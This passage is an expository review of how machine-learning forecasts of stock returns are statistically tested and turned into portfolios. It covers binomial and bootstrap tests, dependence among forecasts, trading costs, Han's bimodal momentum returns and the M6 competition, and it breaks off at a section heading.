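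Briola and colleagues tested *DeepLOB* (2018), a neural network that reads the last 100 states of the order book. They found that its performance depended on how each stock trades, particularly on its tick size, according to Bartolucci's later summary, and that high forecasting power did not necessarily give signals a trader could act on. They concluded that standard machine-learning scores are inadequate for order-book forecasts and proposed measuring the probability of correctly forecasting a complete transaction instead.

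A trader must open a position and later close it to complete a transaction, so one correct class prediction is not enough. If a model were right 70 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get both predictions right only 49 percent of the time.

The spread can also erase the profit from a correct forecast. Suppose a share trades with a one-cent spread, the smallest possible, and a model correctly forecasts a one-cent rise in the mid-price. A trader who buys immediately pays half a cent above the mid-price and, after the rise, sells for half a cent below the new one, so the profit before fees is zero. In the break-even formula from the previous section, the cost c equals the move m, so the required accuracy is 100 percent. Larger moves would be profitable, but the "up" class does not separate them from one-cent moves. With a wider spread, a correct forecast of a one-cent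 rise loses money.

The original simulation in *DeepLOB* left out the spread by assuming that all trades took place at the mid-price, and it compared profits before fees. It was meant to rank models and does not show what a trader would have earned. Traders can try to avoid paying the spread by posting their own offers and waiting, but those offers may not be accepted, and an offer to buy is least likely to find a seller when the price is about to rise.

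## A binomial test on 3.34 million ten-class forecasts

The models of Bai and Pukthuanthong named the right tenth of the monthly return ranking 15 to 16 percent of the time, which is more than ties between stocks can explain. To rule out luck, they ran a binomial test on all 3.34 million forecasts and concluded that share prices do not reflect all available information. The test assumes that forecasts are independent, but the same events affect the roughly 4,900 stocks in each month. The accuracy would still be statistically significant after any plausible correction for this. The conclusion about prices is weaker, because it also depends on whether investors could have profited from the forecasts after costs.

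### The reported accuracies and p-values

Bai and Pukthuanthong trained 22 models. Ten were neural networks with one to four hidden layers, and twelve combined many decision trees, each of which classifies a stock through a series of yes-or-no questions. The inputs were about a hundred characteristics of each company, such as past returns, trading volume and profitability. To avoid using information that investors did not yet have, they delayed market data by at least one month, quarterly accounts by four months and annual accounts by six. Each model assigned a probability to each of the ten classes, and its forecast was the most probable class.

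| | Accuracy | Correct forecasts in an average month (of 4,887) |
|---|---|---|
| Always naming the largest class | 10.16% | 497 |
| Persistence rule | 11.7% | 572 |
| Least accurate model (a neural network) | 15.0% | 733 |
| Most accurate neural network | 15.4% | 753 |
| Most accurate tree models | 15.8% | 772 |

The draft prints a p-value of 0.000 for every model against both baselines. A p-value is never exactly zero, so these are small numbers rounded to three decimals. The standard error of the accuracy, if the forecasts are independent and the chance rate is 10.16 percent, is

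$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1016 \times 0.8984}{3{,}342{,}486}} = 0.000165,$$

or about 0.017 percentage points. An accuracy of 15.8 percent is 5.64 points above the chance rate, which is about 340 standard errors. Even the least accurate model is about 290 standard errors above it. The exact binomial p-value for the best models would be a decimal point followed by roughly 22,000 zeros.

With a standard error this small, almost any improvement over the baseline is statistically significant. A model with an accuracy of 10.19 percent would pass the test at the 5 percent level by making one or two more correct forecasts a month than the baseline's 497.

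The comparison with the persistence rule has another flaw. The binomial test treats the rule's 11.7 percent accuracy as a known chance rate, but the rule is a competing forecaster scored on the same stocks. McNemar's test would be a better choice because it compares two forecasters case by case. It would probably lead to the same conclusion here, since every model beats the rule by at least 3.3 percentage points.

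### Forecasts that share a month

Ranking stocks against each other removes market-wide moves but not the effects of events specific to one industry or type of company. If a model puts most drug makers in the worst class and a change in the law then raises share prices across the industry, hundreds of forecasts go wrong for the same reason.

Forecasts for the same stock in different months are also related. The 3.34 million forecasts cover 26,302 stocks, so the average stock appears in 127 months. Many of a stock's characteristics, such as its industry, rarely change, so a model that misjudges the stock in one month is likely to misjudge it in the next for the same reason.

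Dependence can also make a score less variable. A model that always forecasts class 7 gets almost the same accuracy every month, because the ranking fixes the size of each class. But when a model gives different forecasts for different stocks, correlation between the forecasts usually makes its score more variable.

A short derivation shows how much this matters. Each forecast still contributes a variance of σ² = p(1 − p), as in the binomial test, but suppose that the correctness of any two forecasts for the same month has correlation ρ. The variance of the number correct among m forecasts is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, or mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the month's accuracy:

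$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/m, so the term in brackets is the factor by which dependence inflates it. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, because they face the same problem when they interview several people from one village. If the months are independent of each other, the effective sample size of n forecasts is

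$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Bai and Pukthuanthong do not report ρ, so the table shows what several assumed values would imply for the most accurate models and for a hypothetical model that beats the baseline by 0.1 points.

| Correlation within a month | Effective number of forecasts | Standard error (points) | 15.8% accuracy, in standard errors above chance | 0.1-point edge, in standard errors |
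|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,342,486 | 0.017 | 341 | 6.1 |
| 0.001 | 568,000 | 0.040 | 141 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 67,000 | 0.117 | 48 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 6,800 | 0.37 | 15 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 684 | 1.16 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to detect in most data sets, but here each forecast has that correlation with 4,886 others, which reduces the effective number of forecasts from 3.34 million to about 67,000. The models' accuracy is still 48 standard errors above chance, but the 0.1-point edge goes from highly significant to not significant. The last row assumes that each month's forecasts are either all right or all wrong. Even then, an accuracy of 15.8 percent would be almost five standard errors above chance.

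Once ρ is above zero, adding stocks provides little evidence, and adding months provides much more. As the number of stocks m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of months divided by ρ, which is 68,400 for 684 months and a correlation of 0.01. Doubling the number of stocks would raise it only from 67,000 to 67,700.

The formula is an approximation. It assumes all months have the same number of stocks, while the actual number ranged from about 2,000 to 7,900. It also ignores any correlation between months.

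### Testing the monthly accuracies

A simpler method needs no value for ρ. Each month is scored separately and that month's baseline is subtracted, which gives 684 differences. The average difference is the model's edge, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √684. Positive correlation among a month's forecasts makes the monthly scores vary more, so the standard error already accounts for it.

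The variation in monthly accuracy can also be used to estimate ρ. With 4,887 independent forecasts a month and a chance rate of 10.16 percent, monthly accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. A standard deviation of about 1 point would imply a ρ of about 0.001, and one of about 3 points would imply a ρ of about 0.01.

The differences in neighbouring months may also be correlated. If the correlation between one month's difference and the next is φ, and it decays geometrically over longer gaps, the variance of a long-run average is multiplied by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). For φ = 0.3 the factor is 1.86, so the standard error rises by 36 percent. Researchers usually correct for this with Newey–West standard errors, which add the covariances between nearby months.

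Accuracy varied with the state of the market. Bai and Pukthuanthong found that one tree model's monthly accuracy had a correlation of 0.15 with the market's return from 1992 to 2019. The correlation rose to 0.39 with rolling windows of 60 months and 0.81 with windows of 240 months. The last figure means very little, because 28 years contain only one non-overlapping 240-month window.

*Rank-size analysis of optimal portfolio weights with a reverse-engineering application* (2026) reports results this way for a different classification problem. A random forest had to identify which kind of model had produced a portfolio of FTSE 250 shares. It was right 65.4 percent of the time on average, against a chance level of 25 percent. The paper lists the accuracy for each block of time, along with the mean, the standard deviation and a 95 percent confidence interval, so readers can see how much accuracy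 varied between periods. A single pooled p-value would not show that variation.

### The block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a result could vary by luck, by drawing new samples from the data at hand. A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive periods, so that the new samples keep the dependence between neighbours. Liu, Bu and colleagues, in *Are financial returns really predictable out-of-sample?*, apply it to forecasts of a single series. The same method works for thousands of stocks if each month stays whole:

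1. Treat all the forecasts and outcomes of one month as a single unit.
2. Choose a block length, such as 12 months. A history of 684 months contains 673 blocks of this length, counting those that overlap.
3. Draw 57 blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into a new history of 684 months.
4. Calculate the model's edge over the baseline in the new history, and subtract its edge in the real data. The results then centre on zero, as they would if the model had no skill.
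5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of results that exceed the edge in the real data.

Liu and colleagues also divide each result by its estimated standard error, which generally makes a bootstrap more accurate.

The simulations tested the method on artificial returns from four formulas. In two of them, the average return was unpredictable, so a test at the 10 percent level should find predictability in about 10 percent of trials. In the other two, each return depended partly on the previous one. Each forecast used the previous return and a relationship estimated from the last 100 observations. There were 1,000 trials for each setting.

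The ordinary tests were unreliable in small samples. With 250 observations of the simplest unpredictable series, the Pesaran–Timmermann test of direction rejected the null hypothesis in only 3.8 percent of trials, which is too few. A test based on trading profit rejected it in 5.0 percent. When volatility was clustered, as it is in real markets, the profit test rejected too often. The bootstrap versions were generally closer to the intended rejection rates and had about 10 to 20 percent more power.

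In the simulations, the bootstrap had more power at every block length tested, from 1 to 15. A block of one observation ignores dependence over time, so much of the gain probably came from replacing the normal approximation, not from handling dependence. Each simulation covered only one series, with two classes and at most 1,000 observations. The results support using a bootstrap for short series, but they don't show how well it handles thousands of stocks that move together.

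### A test for many classes and slow-moving series

Two series that both change slowly can look related by coincidence. If a stock and its forecast both spend the same three years in the lower classes, the 36 matching months are closer to one coincidence than to 36 independent ones. The 1992 Pesaran–Timmermann test does not account for this, but their 2009 test does, and it works for any number of classes.

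With ten classes, the researcher first replaces the outcome with nine indicators, one for each of the first nine classes. An indicator is 1 if the return fell in its class and 0 otherwise. A tenth indicator would be redundant, because a return in none of the first nine classes must be in the tenth. The researcher converts the forecast in the same way.

The test then regresses the outcome indicators on the forecast indicators and the previous period's indicators for both. The earlier values control for what the past alone can explain. The test statistic is the number of periods multiplied by the sum of the squared canonical correlations between the two current sets after this adjustment. Canonical correlations are the correlations between the best-matching combinations of the two sets. If the forecasts carry no information, the statistic has approximately a chi-squared distribution with 9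 × 9 = 81 degrees of freedom and exceeds 103 about 5 percent of the time. With two classes and no earlier values, it equals the square of the 1992 statistic.

This test suits a long series of forecasts for one asset, such as a stock index, better than it suits the sample of Bai and Pukthuanthong. Each regression needs 28 coefficients for each outcome indicator, but the average stock has only 127 months of data. The researcher would also have to combine the results for thousands of stocks over the same months. And the test detects any relationship between forecasts and outcomes, so the forecasts would pass even if stocks in the top forecast class usually ended up in the bottom one.

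### Forecasting 1963 with data from 1992

Bai and Pukthuanthong split their data at the end of 1991. They trained models on 1963 to 1991 to forecast 1992 to 2019, and trained the same kinds of model on 1992 to 2019 to forecast 1963 to 1991. The table's accuracies are calculated from both sets of forecasts together. Bai and Pukthuanthong call all of these forecasts out-of-sample, which is true in the sense that no model trained on the outcomes it forecast. But no investor could have made the forecasts for 1963 to 1991, which cover 29 of the 57 years, because those models were trained on later data.

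They defend this design by arguing that their models do not depend on the order of the months, and that applying later rules to earlier data is a demanding test of whether the rules are general. They compare this to testing the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for option prices. Traders could use the formula after its publication, but whether it described earlier prices is a real question.

This is a reasonable defence if the question is whether the same patterns existed in both periods. It doesn't show that anyone could have exploited them in 1970, which matters for the claim about market efficiency.

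Even the forecasts for 1992 to 2019 contain some hindsight. The inputs follow a list of company characteristics that other researchers compiled from published studies, many of which used US returns from the same years. A model trained only on data up to 1991 can still benefit from inputs that researchers chose because they predicted returns in later years. The researchers who compiled the list also found that predictability fell after 2003, and an average over 57 years cannot show such a decline. The draft does not yet include the separate results planned for the two periods.

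In another test, Bai and Pukthuanthong trained the models on odd-numbered months and forecast the even-numbered ones, with accuracies from 14.8 to 16.1 percent. The models could use data from March to forecast February, so these accuracies describe the whole period and don't show what an investor could have known at the time. In a July 2025 revision, they train only on earlier data and test the models on 1983 to 2021, with three classes instead of ten.

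### Cross-validation and the binomial test

Cross-validation tests a model on each part of the data in turn after training it on the rest. This creates another kind of dependence, because the cases that test one model help to train another, and it can badly distort a binomial test. Suppose there are 20 days, ten with rises and ten with falls, and a rule always predicts the more common class in its training data. Each day is held out in turn, and the rule is trained on the other 19. If the held-out day is a rise, the other days contain nine rises and ten falls, so the rule predicts a fall, and in the same way it predicts a rise when the held-out day is a fall. The rule is wrong all 20 times. Guessing by coin flip would get all 20 wrong about once in a million attempts, so a binomial test would find overwhelming evidence that an uninformed rule is worse than chance.

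Quentin Noirhomme and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2014 for classifiers that support medical diagnosis. They ran classifiers with cross-validation on random data and found that the number of correct answers did not follow a binomial distribution. They also reanalysed recordings from 16 patients with disorders of consciousness. Accuracy was significant in three patients under the binomial test but in only one under a permutation test. In a study of Parkinson's disease, a result was significant under the permutation test but not under the binomial test.

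A permutation test shuffles the true classes, retrains and rescores the model, and records the accuracy. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled accuracies that are at least as high as the real one. For stocks, the shuffling has to preserve the links between related companies, because shuffling each stock separately would understate how much accuracy can vary by chance.

Leaving one case out hardly changes training data sets as large as Bai and Pukthuanthong's, so this distortion is probably tiny compared with a gap of five points. However, only two trained versions of each model produced all 3.34 million forecasts, so the test cannot measure how much the accuracy would change with different training data.

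### Picking the best of 22 models

If a researcher tests 22 models with no skill, the best of them will usually look better than chance. If the models are independent, the highest score is on average 1.9 standard errors above the true rate. For the ten-class forecasts, 1.9 standard errors is 0.03 percentage points if all forecasts are independent and about 0.2 points if ρ is 0.01. All 22 models beat the baseline by much more than either amount, so the claim that returns are partly predictable does not depend on choosing the best model.

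The choice matters much more for trading results, which vary more than accuracy. Bai and Pukthuanthong ran their models with and without macroeconomic data and calculated the monthly Sharpe ratio of an equal-weighted long-short portfolio for each. Without the data, the best model was a neural network with two hidden layers, which had a ratio of 0.87, while a network with one hidden layer had 0.60. With the data, the one-layer network was best at 0.88, and the two-layer network had only 0.53.

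The results do include some evidence that a sensible model could have been chosen in advance. A boosted-tree model was the most accurate in both training periods, at about 21 percent, and was among the best on held-out data, at 15.8 percent. The five-point drop shows how much of its training accuracy came from memorising chance patterns.

In 1999, Ryan Sullivan, Allan Timmermann and Halbert White studied the effect of a much larger search, testing nearly 8,000 technical trading rules on the Dow Jones index. To estimate how good the best rule would look by luck alone, they used a bootstrap that records the best performance among all the rules in each redrawn history. The best rule over 90 years of data passed this test but did not outperform in the following ten years.

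### What the test says about market efficiency

In an efficient market, prices reflect all available information, so nobody can expect to profit from public information. Bai and Pukthuanthong regard the largest-class baseline as the best accuracy possible in such a market, so they treat a significantly higher accuracy as evidence against efficiency. They call the binomial test a joint test of predictability and market efficiency.

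However, market efficiency limits how well investors can predict a stock's average return. Its class can still be predictable, because volatile stocks land in both the top and bottom classes more often. Average returns can also differ between stocks without any mispricing, if investors demand higher returns for holding riskier ones.

Bai and Pukthuanthong accept part of this objection. Following the economist Eugene Fama, they write that predictability is evidence against efficiency only if it produces profits that trading frictions cannot offset. They argue that their portfolios meet this condition. The two-layer network's equally weighted long-short portfolio earned 3.4 percent a month, and a portfolio that gave larger companies more weight earned 1.9 percent. The market earned about 1 percent.

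None of these figures subtracts trading costs. The draft defines turnover but doesn't report it for the portfolios. A long-short portfolio that replaces all its holdings every month makes four trades per dollar invested on each side, as Fischer and Krauss's did every day. At that turnover, the network's equally weighted portfolio would break even at a cost of roughly 0.85 percent per trade, and the weighted one at roughly 0.48 percent. If half the holdings stayed in place each month, these break-even costs would double.

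Costs of this size were common for part of the period. On a $10 share quoted in eighths of a dollar, the smallest possible spread costs 0.63 percent per trade. Until May 1975, investors also paid fixed brokerage commissions, and short sellers pay to borrow shares. Trading is much cheaper today, so the profits may have survived costs in later years, but results pooled over 57 years cannot show whether they did.

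The reported gains are also too large for real investors to have earned. The equally weighted portfolio would have turned $10,000 in 1963 into $48.6 trillion by the end of 2019, more than all listed US companies were worth at the time. Trading at even a small fraction of that scale would have moved prices and removed the profit.

Their analysis of trading frictions is also inconclusive. They regressed each stock's accuracy over its lifetime on its characteristics, added up the significant coefficients in each group of characteristics, and found a positive total only for a group of 15 variables labelled trading frictions. They conclude that stocks with higher frictions are more predictable. If so, the forecasts were most accurate where trading costs most, which makes their own condition harder to meet. But without one of the 15 variables, return volatility, the total is slightly negative.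 The more direct measures of trading costs give mixed results, with accuracy higher for stocks with wide spreads but lower for illiquid ones.

Liu and colleagues show that predictability and profit do not always occur together. Their profit test takes a rule that buys when the forecast is positive and sells short otherwise, and compares its average return with that of a rule that buys and sells short at random in the same proportions. Suppose the market gains 0.5 percent a month on average and the model buys 80 percent of the time. Random trading would earn 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.3 percent a month, so a model that earns 0.4 percent has an excess profit of 0.1 percentage points.

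They applied the test to monthly US stock market returns from 1967 to 2012, using 12 economic and financial variables. Combining the forecasts from different variables significantly reduced squared errors compared with the historical average but did not produce a significant excess profit. Only two variables produced one on their own, and only in models whose coefficients stayed fixed over time. Forecasting one index each month is harder than ranking thousands of stocks, so this result doesn't contradict the accuracy of the ten-class models.

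Bai and Pukthuanthong also argue that an investor with advanced tools can generate private information from public data, citing Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 argument that markets must leave some reward for those who pay to gather information. On that view, even a market that is as efficient as it can be may offer profits, as long as they roughly match the cost of earning them. Nobody could have trained these models in the 1960s at any price, so the patterns from those years are weak evidence that investors overlooked something they could have used.

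The July 2025 revision by Bai and Pukthuanthong drops market efficiency from its title and leaves the binomial test out of the main text. It uses separate regressions for each month to analyse which forecasts were correct, and it reports turnover as a measure of the cost of following the strategy.

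## Momentum stocks and the limits of naming the most likely class

The accuracy of Bai and Pukthuanthong's models depends only on which of a stock's ten class probabilities is largest. The other nine matter to an investor, because a stock most likely to finish in the best tenth of the market can still have an unusually high chance of finishing in the worst. *Bimodal Characteristic Returns and Predictability Enhancement via Machine Learning* (Han, 2022) found this pattern among US stocks with very high or very low past returns. In Han's main test, choosing stocks using all ten probabilities instead of the most likely class lowered accuracy but raised average returns before trading costs.

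### Past winners and past losers

Momentum is the tendency of stocks that outperformed or underperformed others over the past three to twelve months to keep doing so. Researchers have puzzled over its causes since 1993 (Goyal, Jegadeesh and Subrahmanyam, 2025, *Empirical determinants of momentum*). The standard strategy is to buy past winners and sell past losers short. It usually makes money, but it can lose heavily when a market recovers from a slump and the losers rebound.

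Han sorted US stocks each month from 1955 to January 2017 into ten groups by their return over the past year, leaving out the latest month. Han separately sorted the same stocks into ten classes by their return in the following month. Past winners landed most often in the best class and second most often in the worst. Past losers landed most often in the worst class, with a second peak in the best class that was even clearer than the winners' second peak. Most of the groups in between had a single peak in the middle classes.

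The second peak cancels much of the benefit of the first. From 1975 onwards, 13.6 percent of past winners finished in the best class, compared with 10 percent of randomly chosen stocks. But winners finished an average of 4.43 classes below the top, only slightly better than the 4.5 expected for a random stock. Past losers were easier to predict, since 24.7 percent of them finished in the worst class.

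Returns with a single peak can still produce two peaks in the ranking. Suppose stock returns overall follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and one group has normally distributed returns with the same average but a standard deviation of 24 percent. About 14.3 percent of that group will fall in each extreme class and only 8.4 percent in each of the two middle ones. A second group, with a standard deviation of 20 percent and an average return five percentage points higher, has 15.1 percent of its stocks in the best class and 6.3 percent in the worst. Stocks in the two groups are about equally likely to land in the best class, but only the second group has a higher expected return.

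The pattern appeared in most years, so it does not come from mixing good and bad periods for momentum. During the recovery from December 2008 to September 2009, the larger peak for past losers moved from the worst class to the best, which caused large losses for investors who had shorted them. Han also found two peaks among small, illiquid and volatile companies. *Investing in Growth Stocks* reports two peaks for growth stocks and finds that stocks with more pronounced peaks later earn lower returns.

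The evidence from other countries is less uniform. Qin (2023), in *Exploring the International Application of Machine Learning in Asset Pricing*, repeated the test for 2000 to 2019. The distribution for past losers had two peaks in the UK, Japan and South Korea. The distribution for past winners had two peaks in Japan and South Korea but not in the UK. In Japan and South Korea, past winners finished in the worst class more often than in the best. On the Shanghai exchange, the distribution for winners had two peaks, while the one for losers had no clear second peak.

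### What the most likely class leaves out

Han illustrates the problem with two stocks and three return classes. The table adds assumed returns of +10, 0 and −10 percent for the classes.

| | High (+10%) | Medium (0%) | Low (−10%) | Most likely class | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock A | 55% | 0% | 45% | High | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| Stock B | 45% | 55% | 0% | Medium | 4.5% | 5.0% |

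An investor who buys the stock labelled "high" gets A, which has less than a quarter of B's expected return and twice its risk.

The labels nevertheless maximise expected accuracy. If p_k is the probability of class k, a forecast of class k is right with probability p_k, so the best forecast for accuracy is the class with the largest p_k. Here both labels have a 55 percent chance of being right. Calling B "high" and A "medium" would cut expected accuracy to 22.5 percent, because B reaches the high class 45 percent of the time and A never lands in the medium class. But it would also turn an expected loss of 3.5 percent into an expected gain of 3.5 percent for an investor who buys the "high" stock and sells the other short.

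Expected return depends on all the probabilities and on the average return μ_k of each class:

$$\mu = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\mu_k.$$

Accuracy counts all wrong forecasts equally, but an investor who bought the stock can lose far more if it finishes nine classes below the forecast than if it finishes one class below.

### A network that predicted both peaks

Han's main model is a neural network with five hidden layers. Its inputs are a stock's returns over the past 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, measured relative to other stocks, and the market averages of those returns. Han retrained it every year on earlier data only, tested it from 1975 to January 2017, and averaged the results of fifty training runs. The model was right 14.8 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent when the past-return ranking itself was used as the forecast.

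The network's probabilities closely matched how often its picks landed in each class, including the second peak. The information needed to avoid many of the bad picks was therefore available before the month began, but the usual practice of keeping only the most likely class discarded it.

That practice also produces classes of very uneven size, although the true classes are equal. The network put 13.7 percent of stocks in the best class and 20.5 percent in the worst, but only 5.6 percent in the sixth. In a month with 4,800 stocks, an investor would have to buy about 660 and sell about 990 short. The UK, Japanese and South Korean networks in Qin's study also put far more stocks in the worst class than in the best.

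### Five ways to reassign stocks

Han tested five methods that use the full set of probabilities to assign stocks to classes. Each method puts a tenth of the stocks in every class. Han numbers the classes from 1 for the best to 10 for the worst, the reverse of Bai and Pukthuanthong's order.

**Rank** gives each class a fixed number of places and ranks the stocks by their probability of belonging to it. Each stock goes to its most likely class among those in which it ranks high enough for a place. The procedure repeats with the remaining stocks and places until every stock has a class.

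The **Probability** method starts with each stock in its most likely class and moves stocks between neighbouring classes. If class 1 has too many stocks, it keeps those with the highest probability of class 1 and passes the rest to class 2. If class 1 has too few, it takes the most suitable stocks from class 2, and from class 3 if necessary. It repeats this through class 5, then works from class 10 back to class 6.

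Neither method solves the problem of stocks A and B. A has the higher probability of a high return, so both methods still put it in the top class ahead of B.

**Probability difference** scores each stock by its chances of good classes minus its chances of the corresponding bad ones. It assumes that average returns fall in roughly equal steps from class 1 to class 10. The score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{h} (p_k - p_{11-k})(6-k).$$

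With h = 1, it depends only on the chance of the best class minus the chance of the worst. With h = 5, it uses all ten classes and gives more weight to the outer ones. In the three-class example, the best-minus-worst difference is 0.10 for A and 0.45 for B, so B now ranks first.

**Mean return** estimates each μ_k as the average return of that class over the previous twenty years, instead of assuming equal steps. It then ranks stocks by expected return, using the formula above.

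**Sharpe ratio** also takes risk into account. If σ_k is the standard deviation of returns in class k, the variance of a stock's return is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(\sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2) - \mu^2,$$

and the method ranks stocks by μ/σ. The formula gives a high variance to a stock that is likely to land at either extreme. Han designed the method for investors who cannot sell short and therefore care about the risk of the stocks they buy.

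### Lower accuracy and higher returns

The table shows the results for the main network before trading costs. Top-class precision is the share of stocks predicted to finish in the best class that did so. Value-weighted portfolios hold stocks in proportion to company size, and equal-weighted ones hold the same amount of each. The Sharpe ratios are annual.

| Method | Accuracy | Top-class precision | Value-weighted return per year | Value-weighted Sharpe ratio | Equal-weighted Sharpe ratio |
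|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class | 14.8% | 16.5% | 16% | 1.09 | 2.45 |
| Rank | 14.2% | 18.6% | 21% | 1.13 | 2.19 |
| Probability | 14.0% | 17.7% | 22% | 1.11 | 2.23 |
| Probability difference, classes 1 and 10 | 13.0% | 13.3% | 26% | 1.34 | 2.36 |
| Probability difference, all classes | 11.7% | 8.5% | 24% | 1.23 | 2.11 |
| Mean return | 12.5% | 13.2% | 26% | 1.32 | 2.41 |
| Sharpe ratio | 11.9% | 9.9% | 25% | 1.27 | 2.25 |
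| Standard momentum strategy | 13.1% | 13.6% | 19% | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Four of the six reassigned rankings were less accurate than the standard momentum ranking, yet their value-weighted portfolios had about twice its Sharpe ratio. One of these rankings used the probability difference over all classes. Only 8.5 percent of its top picks reached the best class, fewer than random picks would, but they also landed in the worst class much less often. The value-weighted portfolio of its top picks had a Sharpe ratio of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for stocks whose most likely class was the best one.

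Reassignment helped less in equal-weighted portfolios. It raised average returns, but no method improved on the Sharpe ratio of 2.45 from using the most likely class. This may be partly because the unadjusted portfolio holds more stocks and so is more diversified, and Han warns against comparing the portfolios too closely. Reassignment also helped less when the inputs were the past twelve monthly returns. Ranking by mean return then gave a value-weighted Sharpe ratio of 1.08, against 1.10 for the most likely class.

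The ratio of 1.34 is the highest among 24 combinations of model and reassignment method that used only past returns. The lowest was 0.94. All 24 beat the standard momentum strategy, so that advantage does not depend on picking the best combination. But because 1.34 is the best of 24 results, it is a generous estimate of what an investor could have expected.

### Models that use the order of the classes

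An ordinary classifier ignores the order of the classes, so during training a near miss counts the same as a forecast at the wrong end of the ranking. Han therefore also tested an ordinal classifier, which estimates the probability that a stock will finish in the best class, in the best two, and so on up to the best nine. Subtracting each probability from the next gives the probability of each class.

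The ordinal classifier was less accurate, at 13.8 percent, and put even fewer stocks in the best class (6.8 percent, compared with 14.6 percent in the worst). With reassignment by mean return, its value-weighted Sharpe ratio was 1.34, almost the same as the ordinary network's 1.32, but it took more than five times as much computation to train.

Another alternative is ordinal regression, which predicts a stock's place in the ranking as a single number. A stock with a high chance of landing at either end gets a middling forecast. This avoids the errors of choosing the most likely class, but the forecast does not show the stock's risk. In a comparison where every model also received company size as an input, the regression had a value-weighted Sharpe ratio of 1.32. The ordinary network had a ratio of 1.39 when stocks were sorted by their most likely class and 1.66 when they were reassigned by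 mean return.

Han credits reassignment for the network's lead. But the probability difference over all classes, which is also close to a forecast of average rank, reached 1.61 with the same inputs. Much of the lead over regression may therefore come from learning ten separate probabilities, which gives the network more detail to learn from than a single rank.

### How far trading costs reduce the returns

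Han calculated trading costs only for the version with company size as an input and reassignment by mean return. That version replaced about 83 percent of the stocks on each side every month.

| Cost of each purchase or sale | Value-weighted return per year | Sharpe ratio | Equal-weighted return per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 1.66 | 52% | 2.84 |
| 0.10% | 31% | 1.46 | 48% | 2.65 |
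| 0.30% | 23% | 1.09 | 41% | 2.27 |
| 0.35% to 1.98%, depending on year and company size | 5% | 0.22 | 20% | 1.06 |

At 83 percent turnover, the portfolio makes about 3.3 dollars of trades a month for each dollar invested on each side, so every 0.1 percent of trading cost lowers the annual return by four percentage points. The value-weighted portfolio breaks even at a cost of about 0.88 percent per trade. The drop in annual return from 35 to 5 percent implies an average cost of about 0.75 percent in the last row.

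The version that used momentum inputs alone earned 26 percent a year before costs. If it traded as often, an average cost of 0.75 percent would reduce that return by about 30 percentage points, turning the profit into a loss. Trading costs for large companies since 2002 are at the bottom of the range, so an investor in recent years would have kept more of the return. But costs were higher for much of the test period, so the gross Sharpe ratio of 1.34 overstates the risk-adjusted return an investor would have earned over the whole period.

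### When the two rankings agree

The most likely class can be a good guide to expected return. In the three-class example, A would have a higher expected return than B if A's chance of a low return fell below 10 percent and its chance of a medium return rose by the same amount. A would also rank first at its original probabilities if the gain in the high class were more than 4.5 times the loss in the low class. With only two classes and moves of the same size for every stock, the rankings always agree, because expected return increases with the probability of a rise.

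He, Lyu and Zhou (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing with Probability Forecasts*, give a more general condition. They apply the earlier formula for the chance of a rise, which assumes normally distributed returns, to the gap between a stock's return and the market's. The probability that the stock beats the market is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_{\text{market}}}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that gap. Ranking stocks by this probability is the same as ranking them by expected outperformance per unit of risk. It matches a ranking by expected return only if σ_i is the same for every stock. A stock expected to beat the market by 1 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percent has a 57.9 percent chance of beating it. One expected to win by 2 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent has only a 54.0 percent chance.

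With ten classes, unequal volatility can give a stock a better label than another stock with a higher expected return. Suppose monthly returns across the market have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percent. A volatile stock with an expected return of 1 percent and a standard deviation of 15 percent is most likely to land in the best class, with a probability of 21.5 percent. A calmer stock with an expected return of 3 percent and a standard deviation of 7 percent is most likely to land in the third-best class. Ranking by most likely class puts the volatile stock first, although the calmer one has three times its expected return and less than half its standard deviation.

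In practice, the two kinds of forecast overlap only partly. For US stocks from 1987 to 2020, He and colleagues used 94 company characteristics to forecast each stock's probability of beating the market. After an adjustment for differences in volatility, long-short portfolios built on these probabilities had annual Sharpe ratios of 1.27 to 1.51, comparable to portfolios built on forecasts of expected return. Combining the two kinds of forecast raised the ratios to between 1.64 and 1.74, which would be unlikely if both ranked stocks the same way.

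Qin's UK results show how much the benefit of reassignment can depend on the portfolio. Reassignment by Sharpe ratio cut top-class precision from 16.6 to 5.5 percent, below the 8.4 percent of all stocks that finished in the best class. It still raised the Sharpe ratio of the equal-weighted portfolio of top picks from 0.48 to 1.07. In value-weighted long-short portfolios, the annual return was 18 percent and the Sharpe ratio 0.53 with or without reassignment by mean return, so for larger UK companies choosing the most likely class worked just as well for an investor.

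## The M6 competition: five-class forecasts and portfolios judged side by side

Researchers tested Han's network and most of the other models so far on past years, and built portfolios from the forecasts. The M6 competition, which ran from March 2022 to February 2023, required entrants to submit both a forecast and a portfolio, and scored both on returns that were unknown at the time of submission. In *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023), Makridakis, Spiliotis and the other organisers found almost no relation between how well teams forecast and how well they invested. This is probably partly because a team could improve its forecasting score by predicting an asset's volatility, without knowing whether the asset would do well or badly.

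### Two entries every four weeks

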